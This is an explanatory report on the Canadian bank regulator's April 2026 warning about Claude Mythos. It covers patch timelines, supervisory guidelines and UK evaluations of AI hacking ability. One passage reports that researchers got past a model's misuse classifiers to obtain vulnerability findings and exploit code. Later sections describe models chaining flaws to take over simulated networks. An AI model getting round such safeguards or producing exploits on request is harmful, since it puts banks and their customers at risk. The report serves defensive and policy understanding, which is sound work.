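# The Canadian bank regulator's April 2026 warning about Claude Mythos

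## OSFI, Claude Mythos and how banks fix software flaws

On 29 April 2026 the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), the federal agency that supervises Canada's banks and insurers, emailed the executives in charge of technology, information security and risk at those institutions about the newest artificial intelligence models. It named one of them, Claude Mythos, made by the American company Anthropic. OSFI wrote that such models "significantly compress the timeframe for effective risk mitigation", meaning that banks and insurers would have less time to find and fix weaknesses in their software before somebody exploited them. Reuters obtained a partly redacted copy of the email under Canada's Access to Information Act and reported on it in July in a story that GDN Online carried.

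### OSFI's remit and the force of its instruments

OSFI is a prudential regulator, which means it monitors whether financial institutions stay solvent and keep operating. It supervises federally regulated banks, including the six that dominate Canadian banking, as well as insurers and some pension plans. It also has a newer national security mandate. In its risk outlook for 2026–27, OSFI said "integrity and security" had been its top risk the year before. It listed cyber risk, technology, outside suppliers and AI alongside the top risks for 2026–27, as areas where substantial work was continuing.

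None of this gives OSFI authority over the companies that build AI models. When Reuters asked about the email, OSFI replied that its focus "is not the technology itself" but how institutions govern and manage the risks of using it. OSFI's warning about Mythos is therefore addressed to banks about their own defences and places no obligations on Anthropic.

How much a bank must do about such a message depends on the kind of document OSFI puts it in. Statutes passed by Parliament, such as the Bank Act and the OSFI Act, rank highest, and institutions must obey them. For example, since 16 July 2026 OSFI may label its most sensitive emails and documents "Protected B-Financial", and it tells recipients that the OSFI Act imposes legal duties to keep that information confidential.

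OSFI writes guidelines that set out what it expects of institutions, and its supervisors judge institutions against them. Three are relevant to Mythos: B-13 (July 2022) on technology and cyber risk, B-10 (September 2023) on outside suppliers, and E-21 (August 2024) on operational resilience, which is the ability to keep critical services running through a disruption. Guidelines are not laws, but a bank that falls short of one can expect its supervisor to ask it to fix the problem.

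Technology risk bulletins have the least force. They describe sound practices that institutions can apply "at their discretion" and "are not regulatory expectations", according to the standing notice on OSFI's *Technology Risk Bulletin* page.

OSFI's April 2026 bulletin, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, contains both expectations and suggestions for banks using or facing "frontier" models, meaning the most capable ones available at the time. On governance, OSFI wrote "we expect" and pointed to numbered principles in its existing guidelines B-13 and E-21. The lists of practical measures that follow all open with "Institutions can consider". A bank that ignores the suggestion to install software fixes faster has therefore not broken any rule in the bulletin. If its fixes arrive too late, though, it may still fall short of B-13, because OSFI reads several of that guideline's principles as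 requiring timely identification and mitigation of risk.

### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, three weeks before OSFI's email. Anthropic attributes the general-purpose model's skill in computer security to how well it writes and reasons about code. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) says that AI models can now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". The company reported using Mythos to find thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

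Anthropic did not sell the model to the public. It expected other developers to reach similar capabilities soon, which would then spread to people with no commitment to using them safely. It also lacked safeguards good enough to detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. Restricting access would give defenders a head start. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, published on the day of the announcement, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) agreed that the software industry needed time to prepare.

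Project Glasswing gave that head start to selected organisations, which could use Mythos to search for weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software, the freely shared code on which much commercial software depends. Anthropic's launch partners were Apple, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the Linux Foundation and one bank, JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, and promised to report publicly on the lessons within 90 days.

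Software companies on the list could repair products that banks buy, so a bank could benefit without using Mythos itself. But a bank outside the programme could not use the model to check its own code or judge first-hand how serious the threat was. Within days, at the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and World Bank in Washington, executives of a large bank and a financial infrastructure group, both based in Europe, complained that they had not yet been able to test the model, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*, a Financial Times report. The heads of Morgan Stanley and BNY, two American banks, said their banks were already working with it.

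Later releases need some care, because secondary accounts disagree about the dates. The Canadian law firm McCarthy Tétrault, for instance, writes in McCarthy Tétrault's *Managing the AI Risks in the Financial Sector* that Anthropic made a version of Mythos generally available "only in July", under the name Fable 5. The launch was in fact on 9 June. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) give that date, and the news site Axios covered the release the same day in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). July was when the model came back after a suspension. Anthropic's own pages give this sequence:

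| Date in 2026 | Event | Who could use the models |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | Glasswing partners and more than 40 other organisations |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Fable 5: the public. Mythos 5: Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | The US government imposes export controls; Anthropic suspends both models | No customers |
| 26 June | The US government approves a partial return of Mythos 5 | Mythos 5: a set of US organisations |
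| 1 July | Fable 5 returns, a day after the controls end | Fable 5: the public. Mythos 5: selected organisations |
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Fable 5.1: the public. Mythos 5.1: vetted partners |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Fable 5.2: the public. Mythos 5.2: organisations that Anthropic approves |

Fable and Mythos are two versions of the same underlying model. Anthropic said at the June launch that they differ in their classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor requests for signs of misuse. If a Fable 5 user asked for help attacking a computer system, a classifier would redirect the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. Anthropic lifted the cyber security safeguards in Mythos 5 so that approved defenders could use it for their work.

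The June suspension began after Amazon researchers found a gap in those safeguards. They could prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models, wherever they were. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Anthropic argued in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass had exposed nothing unique to Mythos, since less capable models could find the same flaws. It still trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The episode showed that institutions outside the United States could lose access to a defensive tool overnight because of a US government decision.

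On 29 April the only Mythos model was the Preview, and only organisations that Anthropic had selected could use it. Ordinary criminals could not buy access, so OSFI was warning largely about future attacks. A public version with restricted cyber abilities came out six weeks later. By the time Reuters reported the email in July, anyone could use Fable 5.

By December 2026 there were stronger models than Mythos Preview, including the two November models described in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic charges by the token, a fragment of text a few characters long. The November models cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of Mythos Preview's prices of $25 and $125. Access to the Mythos line has also widened, though it remains closed to the general public. In October Anthropic opened an expanded verification programme, with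 three tiers, that security professionals can apply to. It moved existing Glasswing members into one of the tiers.

### From a flaw to an installed fix

The "timeframe" in OSFI's email refers to a routine that every bank runs constantly. Suppose a bank records payments in a database program bought from a software company, the vendor, and the program contains a mistake that would let an outsider read customers' records. A flaw that an attacker could use is called a vulnerability. Vulnerabilities can go unnoticed for decades. Anthropic used Mythos to find one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years.

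Eventually somebody finds the flaw. An honest finder tells the vendor, whose programmers write a patch, a software update that removes the vulnerability. The vendor sends the patch to its customers, including the bank. The bank tests it on a copy of its systems to check that nothing breaks, then installs it on the machines that handle real payments. Until the bank installs the patch on those machines, its records are as exposed as before.

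An attacker needs an exploit, which is a working method of using the vulnerability. Developing one has usually taken skill and time. Sometimes one flaw gives an attacker very little, so the exploit has to link several, which security specialists call chaining. Anthropic gave an example from Linux, the system that runs most of the world's servers, in which Mythos combined several vulnerabilities to go from an ordinary user's access to complete control of the machine. Officials in Washington told the Financial Times, in a report carried by The Irish Times, that the model had fundamentally changed the contest between attackers and defenders because it could do this without human direction and on a scale that people could not match.

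The exposure window is the time between when a working exploit exists and when the bank installs the fix. Suppose, for illustration, that the vendor issues a patch on day 0 and the bank, after testing, installs it on day 30. Attackers can compare the old program with the patched one to see what the vendor changed. If they need 20 days to build an exploit, the bank is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts that to one day, the bank is exposed for 29 days, even though it works as fast as before. To get back to 10 days, it would have to install the patch on day 11.

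A zero-day, a vulnerability that attackers can use before a patch exists, is worse. If the exploit in the example appeared five days before the patch, the window would grow to 35 days, and the bank would have nothing to install for the first five. Anthropic uses the term more loosely, for any flaw that the software's developers did not know about, so its thousands of "zero-days" include flaws that attackers may never have found.

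Many banks install patches on a fixed calendar. That worked tolerably when defenders had days or weeks between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation, a window described in The Next Web's *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks*. OSFI warned in its April bulletin that fixed cycles could also let attackers hit many institutions at nearly the same time. Banks buy much of their software from the same vendors, so an exploit that works against one bank may work against every other bank still waiting for its next patching date.

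Banks could respond by testing and installing patches faster, but their own systems slow both steps, partly because those systems are old. The Next Web says that banks run some of the oldest software of any industry, though it gives no figures, and security experts cited by Reuters also singled out the banks' legacy systems. The people who wrote an old program may have retired, and their notes may be incomplete, so the staff who test a patch cannot be sure what else depends on the code it changes. Vendors have stopped issuing patches for some old products, which the bank must then replace or isolate.

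Patching takes more work because a bank's systems are connected. The central record of accounts feeds the bank's cash machines, card payments, website, fraud checks and reports to regulators. A patch to the software for that record can work correctly and still disrupt a program several connections away, so testers have to check the connections as well as the patched program. The law firm Blakes, summarising a report by OSFI and Canada's financial consumer agency, describes the same hazard when institutions add AI to their processes, which can cause unforeseen problems or outages because systems and data are interconnected.

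Installing fixes is also difficult because customers expect to pay and withdraw money at any hour. Engineers often have to restart a system to patch it, and they need a way to undo the change if it fails. Banks therefore save such work for quiet periods, and each month has a limited number of them. OSFI warned in its April bulletin that frequent patching can itself increase the risk of outages, but delay gives attackers more time to exploit a flaw. Where an outside supplier runs the system, the bank has to wait for the supplier to test and install the fix, and the supplier may be doing the same for many other clients at once.

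## The April 2026 email and bulletin

### The three weeks before the email

On Friday 10 April 2026, three days after Anthropic announced Mythos, the Bank of Canada discussed the model with Canada's largest banks and financial authorities. They met as the Canadian Financial Sector Resiliency Group, a partnership of public bodies and private companies that the central bank leads. Earlier that week, US officials had called in the heads of Wall Street banks over the same model.

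The group's job is to keep the financial system running during a crisis. The Bank of Canada explains in *Canadian Financial Sector Resiliency Group* that members run crisis simulations in ordinary times. If an incident threatens the whole system, they share what they know, look for ways to contain the damage and agree on what to tell the public. Members can also ask for a "situational awareness" meeting without such an incident.

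Alexis Corbett, whom the Bank of Canada appointed as its chief operating officer in May 2024, chairs the group. Her co-chairs are two chief information security officers, Hisham El-Bihbety of the central bank and André Boucher of National Bank of Canada. The members include the six largest banks and Desjardins, a financial cooperative based in Quebec. Payments Canada, Interac and TMX Group, the owner of the Toronto Stock Exchange, belong because they run systems that the banks share. The public-sector members are OSFI, the finance department, the deposit insurer, Quebec's financial regulator, the federal consumer and anti-money-laundering agencies, and the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's electronic intelligence agency.

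*Bank of Canada, major lenders met on Anthropic AI cyber risk*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Star, cites a person familiar with the talks who said executives had met to exchange information and views, not to deal with an active or imminent attack. Paul Badertscher, a spokesperson for the central bank, described the purpose in nearly the same words to The Canadian Press and confirmed that Mythos had come up (Karadeglija, 2026). Both accounts fit a situational awareness meeting better than a crisis response.

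An OSFI spokesperson also told Bloomberg, according to The Star's report, that the regulator had no plans for short-term changes to its guidelines "in response to this emerging threat". OSFI would keep sharing information about threats and defences, in coordination with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, the federal government's technical authority on the subject. Anything OSFI sent to banks that spring would therefore have to rest on existing guidelines.

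Evan Solomon, the minister for artificial intelligence, met Anthropic executives on 14 April and said afterward that he was confident Canada's institutions and security systems could withstand any threat from the model (Osman and Hemmadi, 2026). Three days later Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada, was more guarded. "I don't think anybody knows the full implications at this point," he told reporters while attending the International Monetary Fund's spring meetings (The Canadian Press, *Anthropic's Mythos shows need to 'come to grips' with AI risks*, CFJC Today, 2026).

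Macklem said policymakers and financial institutions were still in "early discussions" about what Mythos meant for the financial system, and that he had spoken to the chair of the US Federal Reserve about the American approach. He also argued that other models would be able to expose and exploit weaknesses too, so firms and regulators needed a way to manage the problem "on an ongoing basis". François-Philippe Champagne, the finance minister, was in Washington for the same meetings and called Mythos a "test case" for how governments prepare for new technologies.

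FS-ISAC, an industry organisation through which financial companies share information about cyber threats, had issued its own notice, *Sector Risk Advisory* (2026), on 19 April, ten days before OSFI's email. FS-ISAC told members that traditional approaches to managing vulnerabilities "no longer hold" and called for a fundamental shift in operations. OSFI later listed the notice as further reading for its own bulletin.

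### The email and its two released sentences

OSFI sent its 29 April email to chief technology officers, chief information security officers and chief risk officers, according to the Reuters story *Canada Regulator Warns Banks About Cyber Risks of Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (Balu, 2026). Decisions about patching tend to involve all three. The security officer wants a flaw closed, the technology officer has to keep the systems running during the fix, and the risk officer weighs the dangers of the flaw and of disruption against the institution's other risks.

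Reuters quoted two sentences from the email. In one, OSFI made the claim about time and named Mythos as an example of the advanced models it meant. In the other, it wrote that "this bulletin is grounded in our existing guidance" and sets out "sound practices that institutions can adopt" to find risks, reduce them and respond to them faster and more effectively. OSFI redacted further contents, and The Next Web concluded that the regulator's actual recommendations remained partly hidden.

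They may be at least partly public. OSFI's website carries a bulletin dated April 2026, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, that closely matches the email's released sentences. The bulletin's opening line also contains the email's phrase "significantly compress the timeframe". Both texts give Mythos as the example, offer "sound practices", and tie those practices to guidance already in force. The email also calls the text it introduces "this bulletin".

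OSFI therefore probably emailed the bulletin, either in the body of the message, as an attachment or as a link. This is not certain because the email is redacted. OSFI could have sent an earlier draft, or added material for executives that it left out of the public version.

The bulletin is short, and each of its four parts generally describes a risk, refers to principles in OSFI's guidelines and lists measures to consider. OSFI offered no measurements of its own to support the claim about time, though the bulletin's reading list includes an evaluation of Mythos by the UK's AI Security Institute. The bulletin mainly argues that banks may not have designed practices such as patch management and incident response for the scale that frontier AI demands. Like Macklem, OSFI told institutions not to treat the change as "a discrete or time-limited event".

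### Governance

The bulletin begins with governance. OSFI warned that AI systems can act at machine speed with little human oversight, and that threats may change faster than an institution's governance can follow. Boards usually meet on a schedule, so if attackers can exploit a flaw within days, a quarterly report on cyber risk may reach the directors after the damage is done.

OSFI expects governance frameworks to deal adequately with risks from emerging threats and technologies, and it cited three principles in support. Two come from its Guideline B-13, *Technology and Cyber Risk Management* (2022). Under Principle 1, senior management should make senior officers responsible for technology and cyber risk and give the work enough resources. Under Principle 2, an institution should have a technology and cyber plan with measurable goals and revise it as its environment changes. The third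 is Principle 1 of its Guideline E-21, *Operational Risk Management and Resilience* (2024), which calls for a properly governed and documented approach to operational risk, meaning the risk of loss from people, processes, systems or outside events.

None of these principles mentions AI. OSFI was applying general expectations to a new case, which is consistent with what its spokesperson had said on 10 April. The advantage is that this is faster than writing new guidance. OSFI consulted publicly on a draft of E-21 for three months and took about seven more to publish the final text. The drawback is that Principle 2 doesn't specify how much or how soon the plan should change when the environment does.

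The measures OSFI suggested are somewhat more specific. Institutions can give boards and senior managers timely information on how faster threats affect the institution's ability to prevent, detect and recover from attacks. They can add AI to their existing risk assessments, such as those on cyber security and outside suppliers, rather than assessing it separately. They can also set rules for their own use of AI, including who has access to it and what it may do unsupervised. A bank might allow an AI program to read security records and recommend closing an account, but require an employee to approve the closure. OSFI also suggested setting rules for AI in suppliers' systems, where a bank has less control.

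### Defence under shorter timelines

In the part on defence, which bears most directly on the email's claim, OSFI warned that frontier models could let attackers exploit zero-days rapidly and chain vulnerabilities across complex systems, which makes fixed patching dates more dangerous. It cited principles 5, 9, 14 and 15 of B-13, which cover knowing what systems the institution has, patching them, looking for weaknesses and maintaining several layers of protection.

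Principle 5 covers the asset inventory, a list of the institution's hardware, software and data. An inventory makes it faster to find the systems that need a patch. If a vendor announces a flaw in version 4 of a database program, a bank with a good inventory can look up every machine running that version and see which critical services depend on it. Otherwise, it has to search for those machines and may miss some. OSFI expects institutions to rank assets by importance and, where appropriate, to record how the critical ones depend on each other. It also expects them to track "technology currency", or whether software is up to date and still supported, and to replace software before the vendor stops maintaining it.

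OSFI's first suggestion in this part is to test and deploy vendors' patches faster, more often and in larger numbers. It set no deadline in days, and guideline B-13 has none either. Under B-13, institutions should apply patches "at the earliest opportunity, commensurate with risk" and according to timelines they have established. FS-ISAC advised its members to patch systems that face the outside world first, then internal ones. An attacker can reach an external system directly, whereas a flaw deep inside the network is usually of use only to someone who has already broken in.

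Chaining complicates any such order. Security teams commonly rank flaws by severity and leave the minor ones for later, but a chain can consist of minor flaws. OSFI anticipated this in 2022. Under Principle 14 of B-13, it expects institutions to consider the potential combined effect of vulnerabilities, whatever their individual ratings. This is laborious for human analysts because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of flaws. If AI models make chaining easy for attackers, a bank that postpones its low-ranked patches takes a bigger risk than it would appear from the rankings.

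Some attacks trick people and need no software flaw. In phishing, an attacker lures an employee to a fake login page and collects the password. Many companies add a second check, such as a code sent to the employee's phone, but the attacker can collect the code through the fake page too and enter it on the real site within seconds. A phishing-resistant login prevents this with a cryptographic key stored on a device, often a small plug-in token or the employee's phone. The device responds only to login requests from the web address where the employee registered it. A fake page has a different address, so the attacker gets nothing usable.

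B-13 already covers multi-factor authentication (at least two kinds of proof of identity) for outward-facing channels and accounts with special powers. It does not specify that the method should resist phishing, so the bulletin goes further here. OSFI also suggested cryptographic verification of internal communications. A digital signature lets an employee's software check that a message came from the holder of a particular key. This helps when AI can write a convincing payment instruction in an executive's style, because imitating the style does not produce a valid signature.

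OSFI recommended that banks unable to patch a flaw at once use "compensating controls", which limit what an attacker can do with it. One such control is segmentation, in which engineers divide the network into zones and block all traffic between them except what the business needs. If the bank's public website server and its central record of accounts are in different zones, an intruder who takes over the server must still get through another barrier to reach the accounts.

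Zero trust applies a similar idea by checking the identity and permissions of a user or program each time it tries to reach something. In an older network, a user or program that has passed the outer defences can often move around freely. Under zero trust, a stolen payroll password gives access to little beyond the payroll system. Neither technique removes the flaw, but both can limit a breach to one part of the bank.

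FS-ISAC was warier of such measures and warned companies not to "assume compensating controls suffice". It urged them to end long-standing exceptions, meaning systems they have exempted from patching even though a patch exists. The two positions are compatible, because OSFI recommended the controls only "when immediate patching is not feasible". But a bank with old systems can call patching infeasible for years, and OSFI did not say when a permanent fix should replace a temporary protection.

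### Detection and response

OSFI also encouraged banks to use AI themselves. It wrote that institutions that do not use AI for defence "could face a widening capability gap" as attackers adopt it, and may be unable to spot and rank threats quickly enough. It cited Principles 16 and 17 of B-13, on continuous monitoring and on responding to, containing and learning from incidents. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Frontier artificial intelligence*, published that month, also names Mythos and similarly presents frontier AI as both a risk to reduce and a tool for reducing it.

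Conventional security software often compares files and network traffic with a list of known attacks, so it can miss a new exploit that nobody has added to the list yet. Behaviour-based detection compares current activity with what is normal for the institution. If an account that usually opens 20 customer records a day opens 20,000 in one night, the software raises an alert, even if the attacker's method is new. B-13 has recommended this approach "where feasible" since 2022.

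Such systems also raise false alarms, since an employee may have a good reason to work through the night. Analysts can then get more alerts than they can read. AI can help by grouping related alerts and putting the most serious first, a process called triage. It can also carry out simple responses, such as disconnecting an infected laptop. OSFI suggested connecting these tools to the central systems where banks collect security records, so that the software can link related events, such as an odd login in one office and unusual traffic in another.

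*Joint guidance on opportunities for artificial intelligence in cyber defence*, from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and its Australian, British and New Zealand counterparts, lists similar benefits, including better detection and less repetitive manual work. None of these benefits requires Mythos, which most banks could not get in April. A bank could use other AI models or security products with built-in AI.

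This advice partly conflicts with the part on governance, where OSFI worried about AI acting at machine speed with limited oversight. An automated defence that waits for human approval is slower, but one that does not wait might cut off a payment system because of a false alarm and cause the very outage the bank was trying to prevent. OSFI's answer was to keep "appropriate human oversight for high-impact decisions", and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Top 10 artificial intelligence security actions* gives much the same advice. Neither agency specified which decisions count as high-impact. Disconnecting one laptop presumably does not and shutting down card payments presumably does, but each bank has to decide for itself about the cases in between.

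OSFI also suggested that institutions test their defences against AI-assisted attacks. In a penetration test, specialists look for ways into a system with the owner's permission. In red-teaming, they imitate a particular attacker and try to reach a goal, such as the payments database, without being detected. OSFI already expects regular tests of both kinds under B-13. The bulletin adds the use of AI to these tests so that a bank can learn whether its staff would notice and contain an intrusion that moves faster than a human team could.

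### Resilience, and the danger in patching itself

The final part assumes that some attacks, and some repairs, will disrupt services anyway. OSFI expected the constant discovery and fixing of flaws to put sustained pressure on banks' systems and staff. Its warning that frequent patching can cause outages is in some tension with its advice, two parts earlier, to patch faster and more often.

The guidelines contain the same tension. Principle 9 of B-13 calls for "controlled and timely" patching, and OSFI says institutions should test patches before installing them on live systems, which adds control but takes time. B-13 also says the same person should not be able to write, authorise and install any change, since that would let one dishonest or careless employee alter a live system alone. Dividing these steps among employees can delay a patch by days.

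OSFI's proposed remedy was to "streamline change management and testing practices". It did not describe how, but engineers have several established methods. They can automate routine tests so that a computer runs in an hour what a team would check in a week. They can install a patch on a few machines first and watch for trouble before continuing. They can also prepare a way to restore the old version quickly, to limit the harm from a faulty patch. In E-21, OSFI similarly asks institutions to test significant changes before introducing them and to have contingency plans in case a change fails. All of this is harder on old systems, which may not have automated tests.

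For this part, OSFI cited Principle 6 of E-21, under which institutions should identify their critical operations, those whose failure would endanger the institution or harm others in the financial system, and map everything each one depends on. For cash withdrawals, the map might include the machines, the telephone network, the program that approves each withdrawal, the record of accounts and the companies that maintain them. A bank can use the map to decide which patches need careful testing, such as one to the approval program, and which can go in immediately, such as one to the staff canteen's menu page.

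Banks were still completing this work when the email arrived. According to its *Backgrounder* on E-21, OSFI expected full adherence to the guideline's later sections, including Principle 6, by 1 September 2026. The bulletin therefore relied on maps that some institutions may not have finished.

OSFI was also concerned that suppliers may struggle to maintain service while continuously patching their own products. The bulletin points to Principle 9 of Guideline B-10, OSFI's *Third-Party Risk Management Guideline*. Under that principle, a bank's agreement with a supplier should cover the supplier's ability to keep working through a disruption, and the bank should have contingency plans for its critical suppliers. The supplier should regularly test its recovery plans, tell the bank the results and correct any serious shortcomings.

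A large bank can negotiate such terms with a small software company but has much less influence over a supplier that offers every customer the same contract. OSFI recognises this in B-10 and suggests that banks in that position consider backups and workarounds. A supplier could meet every term of its contract and still be slow to patch, so OSFI's April advice to monitor how suppliers cope with faster repairs addresses a risk that a recovery plan alone would not cover.

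The remaining suggestions are meant to limit and undo damage. Segmentation appears again because the barriers that slow an intruder can also stop a faulty update from bringing down neighbouring systems. OSFI also advised institutions to test their backups and recovery plans under realistic scenarios. A bank may have copied its data every night for years without trying to rebuild its payment system from the copies, and it might not discover that one is missing until an attack.

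### How much faster patching helps

A calculation with hypothetical figures shows why OSFI put so much weight on patching speed. Suppose that a vendor discloses each flaw and issues the patch on the same day, and that a bank tests each patch for five days and installs patches once every 30 days. If a patch comes out exactly five days before an installation date, the bank installs it five days after disclosure. If it comes out slightly later, the bank can't finish testing in time and installs it on the following date, almost 35 days after disclosure. If flaws are disclosed evenly through the month, the average wait is 20 days.

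If attackers need 30 days to build an exploit, the bank is exposed only when its fix takes longer, which happens with one flaw in six. Those flaws leave it exposed for 2.5 days on average, so the average over all flaws is about 0.4 days. If AI cuts the attackers' work to one day, every flaw leaves the bank exposed for between 4 and 34 days. The average is then 19 days, about 45 times as long. The calculation doesn't show whether AI has actually cut the time that far.

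The same method gives the results of changing the patching schedule, the testing time or both:

| Bank's routine (illustrative) | Fix arrives after disclosure | Average exposure if an exploit takes 30 days | Average exposure if an exploit takes 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly patching, 5 days' testing | 5 to 35 days | 0.4 days | 19 days |
| Monthly patching, 2 days' testing | 2 to 32 days | 0.1 days | 16 days |
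| Weekly patching, 5 days' testing | 5 to 12 days | 0 days | 7.5 days |
| Weekly patching, 2 days' testing | 2 to 9 days | 0 days | 4.5 days |

Weekly patching with two days of testing cuts the average exposure to a one-day exploit from 19 days to 4.5. Most of the improvement comes from the schedule. A bank that patches weekly but keeps its five days of testing achieves nearly four-fifths of the reduction, with an average exposure of 7.5 days. If it keeps the monthly schedule and only shortens testing, it still averages 16 days. In this example, a bank worried about outages could greatly reduce its exposure by patching more often, while testing each patch as thoroughly as before.

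But more frequent patching could also cause more outages. The bank now changes its live systems 52 times a year, up from about 12. If each round of patching had a 1% chance of causing an outage, the bank could expect one roughly every two years, compared with one every eight years before. The difference might be smaller, because each weekly round contains fewer patches and staff can trace a fault more easily. It might be larger if staff rushed the testing. The exposure figures measure only how long an attack could succeed, so a bank would still have to judge how likely and how harmful an attack was before deciding how many outages to risk.

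The calculation also assumes that a patch exists from the first day, which is not true of a zero-day. Suppose attackers start using a flaw 20 days before the vendor issues a patch. The bank on the monthly schedule is exposed for those 20 days and then for another 20 on average while it tests and installs the fix, a total of 40. The faster bank, with weekly patching and two days of testing, is exposed for an average of 25.5 days. Even a bank that installed every patch within the hour would be exposed for the first 20 days.

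During that time, a bank can only make the flaw harder to reach, watch for signs that somebody is using it, and be ready to restore what an attacker damages. OSFI's B-13 uses zero-day attacks to illustrate when institutions need compensating controls. A bank has to put those controls in place beforehand, since dividing up a large network can take far longer than the 20 days in the example.

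## How strong the evidence was that AI shortens the time to fix flaws

OSFI's warning rests on three claims. OSFI wrote in its bulletin that Mythos can "identify, chain, and generate vulnerability exploits at machine speed". It assumed that attackers would adopt such models. It also wrote that institutions' patching and incident response "have not necessarily been built to scale". Banks have less time only if all three claims are true. A model that criminals can't get doesn't leave any bank exposed for longer, and a bank that installs every fix within hours loses little if attackers need days instead of weeks to exploit a flaw.

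When OSFI sent its email on 29 April, an independent test supported the claim about the technology. The claims about attackers and banks rested mainly on forecasts and on what regulators knew of the industry's habits. Most of the evidence on those claims came out between June and December.

### Tests of Mythos before the email

The AI Security Institute, a UK government body that evaluates advanced models, had early access to Mythos Preview and tested it independently. Governments wanted verification from someone other than Anthropic, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. The institute had run the same cyber tests on AI models since 2023, so it could compare Mythos directly with earlier models.

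One set of tests used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. Mythos succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

These challenges test skills in isolation, and Mythos was only somewhat better at them than its recent rivals. It stood out more on The Last Ones, a simulated company network that a model has to take over in 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance. The institute estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. These results support OSFI's point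 about chaining, but they are weaker support for "machine speed" because the institute counted steps and tokens and did not report how many hours Mythos took.

The test network had no active defenders and no defensive tooling, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" systems on its own once someone had given it access to the network, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates the computers that control industrial equipment. It got stuck in the part made up of ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial machinery.

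On the other hand, the test may have understated what a determined attacker could do. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, and Mythos was still improving as it approached that limit.

Anthropic's own findings about its model, such as the OpenBSD flaw and the Linux chain, bear more directly on banks than a simulation does, because banks run real operating systems. But Anthropic picked the examples and had a commercial interest in its model looking capable, and people outside Project Glasswing could not repeat the work.

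OSFI also had reason to think that Mythos was not an outlier. By early April, Lyptus Research had measured the longest hacking tasks AI models could manage, in terms of the time a human would need. The limit rose from 30 seconds in 2019 to about three hours in 2026, and since 2024 it had doubled every 5.7 months, The Decoder reported. More tokens raised the limit here too, from 3.1 to 10.5 hours for one OpenAI model given ten million tokens instead of two million.

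### The case for doubt, and what later tests found

Tom Quinn wrote on the technology site Digit that "the jury is still out" on whether Mythos was the fundamental threat that Anthropic described, because the institute could not tell whether the model would work against well-defended systems. That was a fair reading of the evaluation, since The Last Ones lacked the monitoring software and the staff to investigate alerts that a large bank has.

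Others distrusted the publicity. Jowers (2026), in *Mythos or mirage*, a post for the security consultancy Airbus Protect, pointed out that enthusiasm for each earlier wave of machine learning in security had usually been followed by "a sobering reality check", and urged companies to look past the marketing to the operational burdens of such tools. The complaint had some merit in April, because nearly everything the public knew about Mythos's work on real software came from the company that made it.

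The institute published its next result, on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on 30 April, the day after OSFI's email. GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on the hardest challenges, against 68.6% for Mythos, according to Digital Today. (The Mythos figure is lower than the 73% in the earlier evaluation, probably because the institute used a different set of tasks or runs.) GPT-5.5 also solved one task in 10 minutes 22 seconds that the institute thought might take a human expert 12 hours. The Mythos evaluation lacked this sort of evidence for "machine speed", and OSFI did not have the GPT-5.5 result when it wrote.

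GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish The Last Ones. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute saw a general trend in which hacking ability emerges as a by-product of better programming and greater autonomy. If so, any company that builds a good enough programming model will end up with something like Mythos, even if it doesn't intend to.

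Two weeks later, the institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had taken over both of the institute's networks (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The institute then built harder ones. The table shows how often each model took over the networks.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Simulated network | Times solved |
|---|---|---|---|
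| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| 13 May | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| 13 May | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| 1 December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| 1 December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| 1 December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

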